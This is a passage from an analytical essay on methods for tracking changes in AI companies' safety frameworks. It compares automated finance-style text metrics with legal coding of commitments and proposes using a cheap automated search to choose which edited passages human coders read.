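Legal coding takes far more work than the finance metrics, which take almost none once someone has cleaned the text. Stelling and colleagues produced 780 scores, each with quotations and reasons. Zhu's project traced 710 commitments and needed 2,130 checks just to confirm that the quotations matched the documents, although a program can do such checks. Language models have greatly reduced the work in a first round of coding, but researchers still have to test the results.

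Legal codes from one codebook are easier to interpret across companies than finance metrics are. Specificity uses the same formula for every document, but one framework can score higher than another because it includes more dates and test results. Even with legal codes, ranking first in the industry doesn't mean a company has improved since last year. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards because of the new "may be updated" wording, but they still describe that wording as the most explicit reference to such monitoring in any of the twelve frameworks.

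Simple counts are also easier to game. A developer could improve its specificity score by adding dates and committee names, and its DIMI score by deleting "appropriate". Companies do respond to such measures. Sean Cao and colleagues found that, after Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative words in 2011, companies whose filings attracted many automated readers used fewer of those words.

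Developers can game legal codes too, by using "will" only for easy promises, but this is harder to hide because a coder who reads the clause can see how little the promise requires. A published average of strength scores would not show this.

### Using a cheap search before a careful reading

Finance metrics are most useful for deciding what to read. A regulator with a hundred documents and two lawyers can't code every clause each time a company publishes an update. A program can compare every version on the day it appears and list the passages that lost a number, a name or a firm verb. It will also find changes that a developer made without a new version number, and it applies the same rules to every page.

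The best case for legal coding is that it shows what people want to know: what the developer must do now and who can let it do otherwise. It also shows whether a commitment became stronger or weaker, which a low similarity score or a count of edits cannot. Zhu considered treating every edit as a change but rejected the idea because it would mix rewording with changes to a company's obligations.

Combining legal coding with finance metrics makes more sense than choosing between them, provided that the program only selects passages and does not grade the framework. It should first match each old commitment to its likely successor, and a person should check the matches, since a bad match would have hidden the loss of the approval duty for response plans. The program should then list every edited passage, putting those with missing numbers or names or changed verbs first. It should compare verbs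 commitment by commitment, because the verb totals for the safety-case clause are identical.

Coders would then read the edited passages and record each commitment's strength, its precision, who decides, and any change in scope, trigger or consequence. This can save much work when a revision is small. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, Zhu traced 61 commitments, but the company's marked-up copy contained only 15 blocks of edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine produced five material changes. This approach would save much less work on a full rewrite, where nearly every passage has changed.

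Researchers would still need to know how often the ranking puts an important change near the bottom. They could test this with Zhu's released data, whose 710 rows include the old and new wording and the final codes. They could rank the passages automatically and measure what share of the material changes appear in the first quarter of the list. If most changes to scope and consequence come near the end, coders should read the whole list.
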